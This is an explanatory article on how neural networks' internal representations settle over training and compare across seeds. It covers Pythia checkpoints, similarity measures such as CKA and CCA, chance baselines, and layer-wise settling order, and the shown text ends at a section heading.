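# How internal representations of neural networks change over training and across seeds

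## Checkpoints, seeds and three meanings of convergence

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function does some task well. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of a text. Most people follow training by watching the error fall. A smaller body of research studies what structure forms inside the network, when that structure stops changing, and whether a second network, trained the same way from a different random start, ends up with the same structure. The answers matter most to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal parts.

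### Activations and the loss

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list, called its activations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every layer produces one list per token. Pythia-160M, a small language model often used in this literature, has 12 layers and a width of 768, which is the length of each list, so 1,000 tokens of text give a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns at each layer. A representation is such a table for a fixed set of inputs. Researchers search these tables for features, which are directions or patterns that respond to one identifiable property of the input. They also study attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and circuits, which are sets of components that do a task together.

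The loss is the error that training reduces. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, write it in the standard way, as an average over N training examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f(xᵢ, θ) is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the mismatch between them. For a language model, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of one quarter gives a penalty of 1.39, and assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens gives a penalty of 10.8. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, and excess loss is the amount above that minimum.

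At each training step, the optimizer takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far the weights move. Many training recipes raise it briefly at the start and then lower it until the run ends, and this schedule matters a good deal for what "convergence" can mean.

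### Why two runs differ

The two main sources of randomness in training are the weights' starting values, which the program draws at random, and the order of the examples, which it shuffles. A single number, the seed, usually determines both.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished an artifact, which is one particular trained network, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data, the method of drawing initial weights and the loss function. Later work relies on this distinction. A measurement on one artifact supports a claim only about that artifact, so a claim about the procedure requires several seeds. They released 25 copies of BERT, a widely used language model at the time, that differ only in initial weights and data order. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialized chips, which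 partly explains why most researchers train only one.

Seeds can affect how well a model works. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary language-model recipe. Five ended at perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A researcher with only one of these runs could not have known which group it belonged to. Yet people usually publish results from a single run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) sampled 200 model cards at random from fine-tuned models and found only three that give results over more than one run. About 56% of the cards state a fixed seed, and in 84% of those the seed is 42. The cards concern performance scores rather than internal structure, but anyone who studies the internals of one of these models is also relying on a single run.

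### The Pythia checkpoints

Studying training after the fact requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at particular steps. The standard set comes from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which trained language models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. *Pythia* used the same data in the same order for every size, so a difference between two sizes at the same step cannot come from a difference in training data.

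Each run has 154 checkpoints:

| Steps | Number of checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 0 (the untrained network) | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512 | 10 |
| 1,000, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000 | 143 |

Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the whole run covers about 300 billion tokens. The model and batch size stay fixed within a run, so the step number also measures training compute.

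The checkpoint spacing limits which changes can be observed. Eleven checkpoints fall within the first 512 steps, where the network changes fast, but it trains on another 2.1 billion tokens between the consecutive checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The network also changes considerably in that interval. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tracked how well Pythia models separate the senses of ambiguous words such as "lamb", using human judgements of relatedness as the reference. They found marked shifts at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The 14-million-parameter model, a later and smaller addition to the suite, had come close to its final, rather low score by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training. An apparent jump between two such checkpoints could be a gradual change that the schedule is too coarse to show.

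The original Pythia suite has one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Much of what is known about agreement between language-model runs comes from these models.

### Three claims under one word

Papers on training use "converge" for at least three claims about internal structure, and readers often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

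A run may approach its own final state, which is called settling and is measured against the last checkpoint. The distance to that checkpoint is always zero at the end of the run, whatever happened earlier, so reaching zero is uninformative. The useful measurement is how early the run came close and stayed close.

A run may also approach a limiting value, the number that a structural measure would tend towards if training continued indefinitely under the same recipe. Researchers have to estimate this number from the trend across checkpoints, since no checkpoint contains it, and the trend may not have a limit.

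Convergence can also mean that networks from different seeds grow more alike as training proceeds. Each run is compared with another run, and both may still be changing.

An invented example shows that each claim can hold without the others. Someone trains a network for 100,000 steps from each of two seeds, A and B, and measures the average length of one layer's activation vectors, in arbitrary units. A run counts as settled if this average stays within 1% of its final value from step 90,000 on. The last three columns give the final values from further runs trained two, four and eight times as long.

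| What holds | Seed | 50,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling only | A | 16 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| | B | 22 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Limiting value only | A | 24 | 36 | 38 | 52 | 59 | 60 |
| | B | 12 | 18 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Cross-run agreement only | A | 20 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| | B | 24 | 30 | 32 | 41 | 50 | 60 |

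In the settling case, the recipe lowers the learning rate almost to zero by step 90,000. The weights barely move after that, so the measure stops changing, but at a different value in each of the two runs. In a longer run with the schedule stretched to match, the measure ends at yet another value, with no sign of levelling off. This is plausible because van der Wal and colleagues found that the amount of change between neighbouring checkpoints roughly followed the learning-rate schedule.

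In the limiting-value case, both runs are still climbing at step 100,000, by about 5% over the last tenth of training, so neither has settled. They are approaching 60 and 30, and the gap between them is growing. A measure with a limit will settle given enough steps, but a run may stop before it does. In the agreement case, the gap between the seeds halves during the first run and closes in the longer ones, while both values keep rising with every doubling of training length.

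Two other uses of the word cause confusion. In *Through the Looking Glass*, as in much everyday usage, a "converged" run is one where training worked. In optimization theory, convergence means that the weights settle at a point where the gradient is zero, which large networks often never reach. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs and found that the loss levelled off while the size of the gradient stayed roughly the same. They continued one run with a constant learning rate to 300 passes through the data. The loss did not clearly improve after about the 50th pass, and the gradient still did not shrink. The same happened with Transformer-XL, a language model. In training on the small image set CIFAR-10, however, the gradient did go to zero.

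Their explanation is that the weights keep moving while their long-run distribution becomes stable, so averages over time settle even though individual positions do not. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) extends this idea to different starting points, arguing that some quantities that depend only on the function a network computes can converge in distribution whatever the initial weights. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show that the weights have stopped moving. The weights can also move without the structure changing, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

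Networks can also converge in behaviour while their internal representations still differ. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both above 97%. The internal difference at that point averaged 0.139, on a scale where 0 means that the representations are identical according to linear CKA, a similarity score. Five pairs continued to 50,000 shared steps, at which point their difference was 0.190.

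Mutlu trained fresh linear classifiers on the frozen activations, using 500 labelled examples per digit, and found them equivalent to within half a percentage point, so it would be wrong to conclude that one network in each pair had lost something. The experiment covered only five pairs of tiny networks, and Mutlu does not claim that the difference grows with training. But it does show that, even in a very simple setting, equal accuracy does not imply equal internal representations.

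### What a finding in one network is a finding about

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in the final checkpoint of one run. The circuit might appear in every network that does the task well, in every network trained with the same architecture, data and method, or only in that run. The researcher cannot tell which from a single checkpoint, however careful the analysis.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe models as snapshots of a training process and object that most circuit studies examine only one model, often at one checkpoint. When someone identifies a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, nobody typically knows whether it exists in the next size up, in another seed or halfway through training. They want researchers to ask why the model developed a behaviour, because an account of the training process applies to every model that the process produces.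 They also point out that the choice of comparison involves an assumption, since averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise.

Their best example of what can be missed by studying only the final model is neurons that respond to a single class of image. These neurons looked like a natural place to start interpreting a network. Later work found that they harmed performance, and then that they were left over from early training. Someone with only the finished network would have assumed they were useful to it. The untrained network is useful for comparison too, because some interpretation methods give plausible-looking results even on random weights, and comparing with step 0 shows when this happens.

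The position paper also argues that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, because the parts that do a job change while the job stays the same. The evidence comes largely from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One attention head in Pythia-160M began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 1,900) and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,300). The model could still do the task, and its overall method stayed the same as far as their tests could tell. A study of step 10,000 would therefore have listed a head that no longer had this role at step 20,000. However, Tigges and colleagues followed heads rather than single neurons,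 and compared checkpoints and model sizes rather than seeds, so the argument about neuron 347 goes somewhat beyond their evidence.

Not all research needs this kind of generality. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes describing an individual model from seeking general laws, and a map of one network may be enough for the first. A company that wants to know why its deployed model gave a certain answer would learn little from nine other seeds. Biderman and colleagues accept that safety work often needs quick repairs after training, but argue that these repairs keep failing in familiar ways because nobody has found out where the behaviour came from. They support this with an analogy to scaling laws, which already predict a model's final loss from its size and training compute. Whether internal structure is similarly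 predictable is an empirical question, and the paper mainly proposes a programme for answering it.

The easiest first step is to repeat an analysis across seeds. A circuit that appears in every seed can be attributed at least to the training recipe, but attributing it to the task requires finding it again after changing the architecture or the data as well. Rivière and Trott repeated their analysis of Pythia-14M's training across all its seeds. Even comparing seeds requires deciding what counts as finding the same thing twice. Trott notes that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 2 in one run has no particular reason to match head 2 in another. Two heads might correspond because they do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to the same kinds of component or occupy the same region of weight space. When Trott compared heads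 that attend to the previous token across nine seeds of four Pythia sizes, the heads appeared at closely matching times in training, but their positions in the network matched much less closely.

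## How internal structure is measured and compared

The numbering problem that Trott raised for attention heads applies to every unit in a network. Suppose two runs of Pythia-160M each produce a table of activations for the same tokens, with one column per unit. Column 5 in one table may correspond to column 300 in the other, or to a mixture of forty columns, so subtracting the tables would give a large difference even if the two networks did the same thing. Every measure of similarity therefore ignores some differences and keeps others, and two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks because their measures ignore different ones.

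### Which differences should count

Each column of such a table is a unit, or neuron. The mildest change is to reorder the units. A rotation turns every unit into a mixture of the old ones but keeps all the distances between inputs the same. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it shrinks none to zero.

One argument for ignoring all invertible linear transformations of the activations when comparing networks is that they can be undone in the next layer. That layer usually begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, so applying a transformation to the activations and its inverse to the matrix leaves the network's output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues against ignoring all of these transformations. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions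 in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations affects training. The paper also reports that networks with different initial weights developed similar large principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A measure that ignores stretching discards this similarity.

Their other objection is that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the activations are, barring exact redundancies. With 768 units and 500 tokens, for example, the score would contain no information about the activations.

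### Comparing two layers

Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose, ignores rotation and overall scale but not unequal stretching. It takes two tables X and Y whose rows are the same inputs in the same order. The numbers of columns can differ. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. The entries of XᵀY compare every unit in one network with every unit in the other, but the numerator also equals a sum over pairs of inputs: the inner product of the two inputs in X, times their inner product in Y. CKA is therefore high when inputs that point in similar directions in one network also do so in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between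 the two centred tables of inner products.

Large principal components dominate the CKA score. CKA adds up the squared alignment of every component of X with every component of Y, weighted by the product of their variances, so a component with a hundredth of the largest variance contributes almost nothing. Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024), in *Normalized Space Alignment*, tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, by deleting components from the smallest upwards. They counted the damage as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks with different initial weights. CKA detected the damage only after they had deleted about 99% of the components. They were promoting their own measure, which detected it at about 90%, but the weakness also follows from CKA's formula.

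CKA can also be low when nothing important differs. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), rescaling units unequally, duplicating them or adding redundant ones can lower it, and exact agreement on the features that matter does not guarantee a score near 1. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that if one of two otherwise identical networks also carries strong, irrelevant activity in many dimensions, the CKA between them is at most on the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared representation and P is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and P = 1,000, that is about 0.1.

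Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result after any invertible linear map of X or Y. It finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then a second such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Papers often average the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on. A direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the largest one, so noise has a lot of influence. To reduce this influence, SVCCA discards the small principal components before computing the correlations and averaging them, often keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead computes a weighted average, Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with weights αᵢ meant to reflect how much each direction matters to the original activations. Papers compute these weights differently. Kornblith and colleagues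 use the inner products between the i-th canonical variable and each unit, while *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) follows the original code and sums the absolute values of the canonical variable over the inputs.

CKA became popular partly because of a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran on ten small image classifiers, identical except for their initial weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. On transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. Using this test to choose a measure of cross-run agreement is somewhat circular, because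 the test assumes that layers at the same depth in different runs should be similar.

Canonical correlations are also the cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces, one spanned by the columns of X and the other by the columns of Y, in a space with one axis per input. An angle of 0 means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90 degrees means the paired directions are orthogonal. Within a single run, the same calculation can show whether a layer's activity has moved into new directions. If the columns of matrices U and V are the top k principal directions at two checkpoints, the cosines are the singular values of UᵀV (the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions). They do not depend on how much the activations vary along each of the k directions. This version only makes sense when both checkpoints share the same units, since rotating one of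 them changes the angles. Even two random k-dimensional subspaces of a p-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of k/p.

Neighbour overlap ignores distances altogether and keeps only their order. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in X and in Y, and average the share that they have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here N_X(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in X, and n is the number of inputs. The score stays at 1 under any change that preserves every set of nearest neighbours, including rotation, overall scaling and many kinds of bending. Gröger and colleagues use k = 10 in most of their tests. With a small k, the score measures local structure, and it can be high when CKA is low.

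### Probes, effective rank and matched units

A probe learns to predict a label for each input, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations, and is scored by its error on new inputs. Applying an invertible linear map to the activations before training an ordinary linear probe doesn't change its predictions, but it can change them if training penalizes large probe weights. Probe error measures how easily a particular quantity can be read from the layer. Two layers can have the same probe error but different geometry, as Mutlu's pairs of digit classifiers did.

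Researchers can also use probes to check the results of another measure. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and found using CKA that more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer. Linear probes on each layer supported this result, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

Effective rank describes a single matrix, and counts roughly how many dimensions it uses. Divide each singular value σₖ by the sum of them all to get a share qₖ. Then

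effective rank = exp(−Σ qₖ ln qₖ)

If K singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is K. A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 3.46. Using squared singular values, which are proportional to variances when the matrix is a centred table of activations, gives 2.31 instead, so a paper has to state which convention it uses. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) applied the unsquared version to weight matrices in Pythia and divided by the number of hidden dimensions to compare models of different widths. Effective rank does not depend on rotation, overall scale or which directions are in use, so two networks can have the same effective rank but otherwise unrelated structure.

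The strictest comparison matches individual units. It correlates every unit in X with every unit in Y across the inputs and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Kornblith and colleagues trace this procedure to work from 2015. The score does not depend on how the units are numbered or scaled, but rotating the activations can change it. Sparse autoencoders are trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can match these features in the same way, but the dictionaries vary between training runs, so a poor match does not necessarily mean that the networks differ.

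### Four inputs and three networks

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. A network with two units places four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second network holds the same square rotated by 45 degrees, so the first input is at (0.71, 0.71). XᵀX and YᵀY both equal twice the identity matrix, and XᵀY is twice a rotation matrix. Linear CKA is therefore 8 / (2.83 × 2.83) = 1.

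Matching the units gives a different answer. Across the four inputs, unit 1 has activations (1, −1, 0, 0) in the first network and (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71) in the second, which correlate at 0.71. Every other pair of units across the two networks correlates at 0.71 or −0.71, so no other matching gives a higher correlation.

A third network holds the original square with its second coordinate tripled. The table compares each of the two altered networks with the original.

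| Measure | Rotated by 45 degrees | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Error of a linear probe for the original coordinates | 0 | 0 |
| Mean correlation of matched units | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Effective rank (2.00 in the original) | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Replacing the second unit with nine identical copies of itself would also give a CKA of 0.78, because nine copies contribute as much to the inner products as one unit three times as large.

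The 0.71 should concern researchers who think individual neurons carry meaning, but not those who think information lies in directions spread over many neurons.

### The score that unrelated networks get

The neighbour overlap of 1.00 in the table is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. Each of the four inputs has only three possible neighbours, so two unrelated networks would share two thirds of their nearest neighbours on average. The score that a measure gives to unrelated representations is called its null baseline.

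For linear CKA the baseline can be very high. Fill two tables of n rows and p columns with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any column of one table and any column of the other is zero, but the estimate from n inputs typically misses by about 1/√n. There are p² such pairs, so the squared errors add up to about p²/n. Within one table, the p variances contribute about p, and the covariances between columns add the same p²/n of noise. Dividing one total by the other gives

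CKA ≈ (p²/n) / (p + p²/n) = p / (n + p)

Two tables of noise, each with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, therefore score 0.5. With 10,000 inputs, they score 0.09. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for unequal widths, which reduces to p/(p + n + 1) when the widths are equal. For the 768 units of Pythia-160M and 1,000 tokens, the result is 0.43. The variance of real activations is usually concentrated in fewer directions, which tends to lower the baseline, so subtracting this number from a score is not a reliable correction.

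Murphy and colleagues also showed how the baseline can mislead in practice. They compared image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA hardly changed. For magnetoencephalography recordings it did not change at all, so the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the content of the pictures. A debiased version of CKA, which corrects for the inner product of each input with itself, gave zero for the shuffled data.

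The inflation also affects networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two Gaussian representations share a signal, however weak, adding units while keeping the number of inputs fixed pushes ordinary CKA towards 1. Sampling too few units can instead make the score too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a score corrected only for the number of inputs can fall far below 1 for two perfectly aligned populations. This mainly affects brain recordings, but it also affects comparisons of networks when only a small subset of units is kept to save memory.

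Other measures have different chance baselines. For k neighbours and n inputs, the baseline for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, regardless of width. PWCCA approaches its maximum on noise once the width reaches the number of inputs, while SVCCA's score on noise depends little on width. Unit matching also produces correlations by chance. With 768 units and 1,000 inputs, the best match for a unit among unrelated units has a correlation of about 0.1.

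### Calibration by shuffling

Deriving a baseline for every measure and every kind of data would be hopeless. Gröger and colleagues estimate it from the data themselves, using a procedure that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. For a maximum of 1, the steps are:

1. Compute the observed score s for X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, which pairs each input in X with a random input in Y, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times (they used 200 to 500).
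3. Pool the K shuffled scores with the observed score and sort them from lowest to highest. For a significance level α, the threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. For a p-value, count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by K + 1.
5. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

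A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.09, so two papers that both report 0.60 may have found quite different amounts of similarity.

Picking the best-matching pair of layers requires a further correction. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and the highest of 144 chance scores is higher than a typical one. This inflation grows with the number of pairs, so deeper models look more alike by chance alone. To correct for it, researchers shuffle the inputs once, apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recompute all 144 scores and keep only the highest. Repeating this K times gives K chance maxima, and the remaining steps are the same, with the observed maximum in place of s. Using one shuffle for all the layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, which affects how much each additional layer raises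 the chance maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not remove the inflation. Gröger and colleagues tried this on simulated networks of pure noise, and the maximum still rose with depth.

The procedure assumes that, if the two networks were unrelated, any pairing of inputs would be as likely as any other. Tokens from the same document violate this assumption because they resemble each other. The remedy is to keep related inputs together when shuffling, for example by exchanging whole documents of equal length.

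The test is also easy to pass for two runs of the same recipe, because it rules out only the absence of any relationship, and two networks that receive the same inputs will usually have some relationship even before training. An untrained network is a stricter baseline, and Kornblith and colleagues found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks than between trained ones. Calibration has mattered more for comparisons between different models, where it removed much of the apparent convergence in whole-layer geometry.

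### What to compare a checkpoint with

The choice of reference checkpoint matters as much as the choice of similarity measure. Diehl Martinez and colleagues computed linear CKA between each Pythia checkpoint's activations and those of the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, so every curve ends at 1, where the final checkpoint is compared with itself.

When each checkpoint is compared with the final one, the rise in similarity toward 1 can be misleading, as well as the endpoint. For example, a vector of activations might take a step of fixed length between each checkpoint and the next, always at right angles to all its earlier steps, and so never settle. If it starts from zero, its cosine similarity at checkpoint t to the last of T checkpoints is √(t/T), which is 0.45 a fifth of the way through, 0.71 halfway and 0.95 at nine tenths. The curve looks like a network settling down, and it has the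 same shape whether the run stops after 100 checkpoints or 1,000. Similarity to the final checkpoint therefore cannot show that training has finished, but it can show that one layer came close to its final state earlier than another, or that a layer did so much sooner than steady drift would allow.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one measures the speed of change instead. The result depends on the learning rate and on the gap between checkpoints, which is uneven in Pythia. This comparison is no better at detecting whether a representation is approaching a limit. In the same example, the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints reaches 0.995 by the hundredth checkpoint, although the vector has not slowed down.

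Using another run as the reference avoids both problems because it never compares a checkpoint with itself or its recent past. However, the measure must ignore how units are numbered, and two runs can agree while both are still changing.

The most informative comparison is with a known correct answer, which exists only for toy tasks. For example, a researcher can design a process with hidden states and train a small network to predict the symbols it produces. Because the researcher knows the process, they can calculate the exact probability of each state after each symbol and measure a probe's error in reading those probabilities from the activations. Zero error means that the probe can recover the correct probabilities exactly. The researcher still has to run the same probe on the untrained network, because some of the answer may be easy to read from the recent symbols alone.

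### Measures computed from weights alone

Some measures need no input data. The simplest is the weight norm, which gives the overall size of a weight matrix. Another is the effective rank that Diehl Martinez and colleagues computed. Both take little compute, but they can change while the network's function stays exactly the same.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) proves that the norms of a network's weights can change without changing its output. A two-layer network computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, because the factor of 10 passes through ReLU unchanged and W₂ cancels it. The norm of W₁ is now ten times larger and that of W₂ ten times smaller. Any positive number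 can replace 10, so either norm can be made arbitrarily large or small.

Measures based on ratios do not change under this rescaling. They include effective rank and stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. But both can change when each hidden unit's incoming weights are multiplied by its own positive factor and its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor, which also leaves the output identical. For example, if W₁ is the two-by-two identity matrix, tripling the second unit's incoming weights lowers the matrix's effective rank from 2 to 1.75. Linear CKA on the hidden activations can change as well, so computing a measure from activations does not fully prevent the problem.

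Pythia uses a smoother function than ReLU, so this exact trick fails there. However, a similar one works in its attention heads. Each head applies two weight matrices in sequence, with only a weighted average over tokens between them. Combining the first matrix with an invertible map and the second with the map's inverse therefore changes both matrices without changing the head's output.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested a measure called alpha, the exponent of a power law fitted to the squared singular values of a weight matrix. According to earlier work, well-trained layers have an alpha between 2 and 6. They trained 100 small networks on MNIST digits, to an average accuracy of 96.8%, and then reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but often moved alpha far outside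 that range. Replacing a layer with fresh random weights reduced accuracy to chance, yet a fair number of these networks still had an alpha of about 5.

They somewhat overstate how well such resets preserve the network's function. The reset networks gave the same answer as the originals on 96% to 97% of test images, and their loss rose by about 0.3. Resetting the first layer caused a drop of 40 percentage points. The exact argument relies on rescaling, while the resets show that alpha is a poor guide to performance in practice. When they replaced one layer of GPT-2 at a time with random weights, the correlation between alpha and performance was only −0.04.

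Ordinary training doesn't multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10, so a weight measure may still track something real within one training recipe, but it needs to be checked against the activations or the output. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared effective rank with CKA on the activations and describe the relationship they found as purely correlational.

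## How the geometry of whole layers changes during training

Layers near a network's input usually come close to their final state before layers near its output do. Researchers have found this order with several measures, but not in every kind of network.

### Layers near the input settle first

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the similarity measure of that name and applied it to two image classifiers as they trained on CIFAR-10. It compared each layer partway through training with the layers of the finished network. Similarity rose first in layers near the input and later in higher layers, except at the very top. Similarity to the final checkpoint always rises towards 1 as training finishes, but that alone would not produce this order.

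Raghu and colleagues also tested the idea by progressively freezing layers during training. They stopped updating the lowest layers first and worked upward until only the top was still learning. This saved computation, and accuracy on new images went up. If the lower layers had still needed important changes, freezing them should have lowered accuracy, so this is stronger evidence than the similarity scores.

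*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) used projection-weighted CCA and found the same order in LSTMs, an older kind of language model. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) found it again with another measure. But representations also jumped whenever the learning rate dropped, most of all in deep layers, so the learning-rate schedule may partly explain why those layers settle late.

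For transformers, the main evidence comes from the Pythia language models. Each transformer layer has an attention block, made up of attention heads, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured these two outputs rather than the residual stream, which also includes the outputs of earlier layers. In all five model sizes they studied, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, earlier layers approached their final state faster than later layers.

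Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) checked this with a very different measure in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. Their method goes through a collection of texts and builds a dictionary from a layer's activations, adding an activation whenever a weighted sum of a few existing entries fails to reproduce it closely enough. Each entry therefore corresponds to one token in one text. To compare two checkpoints, they divided the number of entries in both dictionaries by the number in at least one.

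They applied this to Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, every 10,000 steps. Only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with the final checkpoint during the last third of training. Just before the end of training, each layer had a lower score than the one before it.

ITDA is a demanding test because whether an activation enters its dictionary depends on a threshold and on the entries already there, so a small change in geometry could replace many entries. CKA has the opposite weakness, since it barely responds to changes in small principal components. A middle layer could therefore look almost settled on CKA but unsettled on ITDA. By both measures, though, the same layers settle first.

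### Why the order might arise, and where it fails

The order in which layers settle follows partly from how networks are built. A layer's activations depend on the weights of every layer below it, so a change in an early layer usually changes later ones too, but an early layer can stay fixed while later ones change. This doesn't explain how much later the deep layers settle. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several proposed explanations: deep layers move further from their starting weights, the loss varies more smoothly with the weights of early layers, or the gradients reaching early layers vanish as the loss falls. In that last case, early layers would stop changing because they no longer receive a useful signal, whether or not they have reached a good state.

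Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate. They computed CKA between many pairs of training times instead of comparing each time only with the end of training. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, different layers changed at different times. In ViT-B/16, a transformer, most layers changed together as the network began to memorise unusual images, and again once it classified almost every training image correctly.

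They attribute this to the transformer's skip connections, which carry the running total from layer to layer. Pythia also has skip connections, so they cannot fully explain the difference. The tasks, the amount of repetition in the data and the learning-rate schedules also differ, and no experiment has separated these causes.

A layer can also look settled early in training because it has learned little. The first layer of ResNet-18 stayed similar to its untrained state throughout training, as measured by CKA. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step size according to its recent gradients, the layer later moved back towards its random starting state, becoming more similar to it than to its state when accuracy on new images was best. This happened only in sufficiently wide networks, and effectively disabling Adam's adjustment prevented it.

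### Larger models get there sooner

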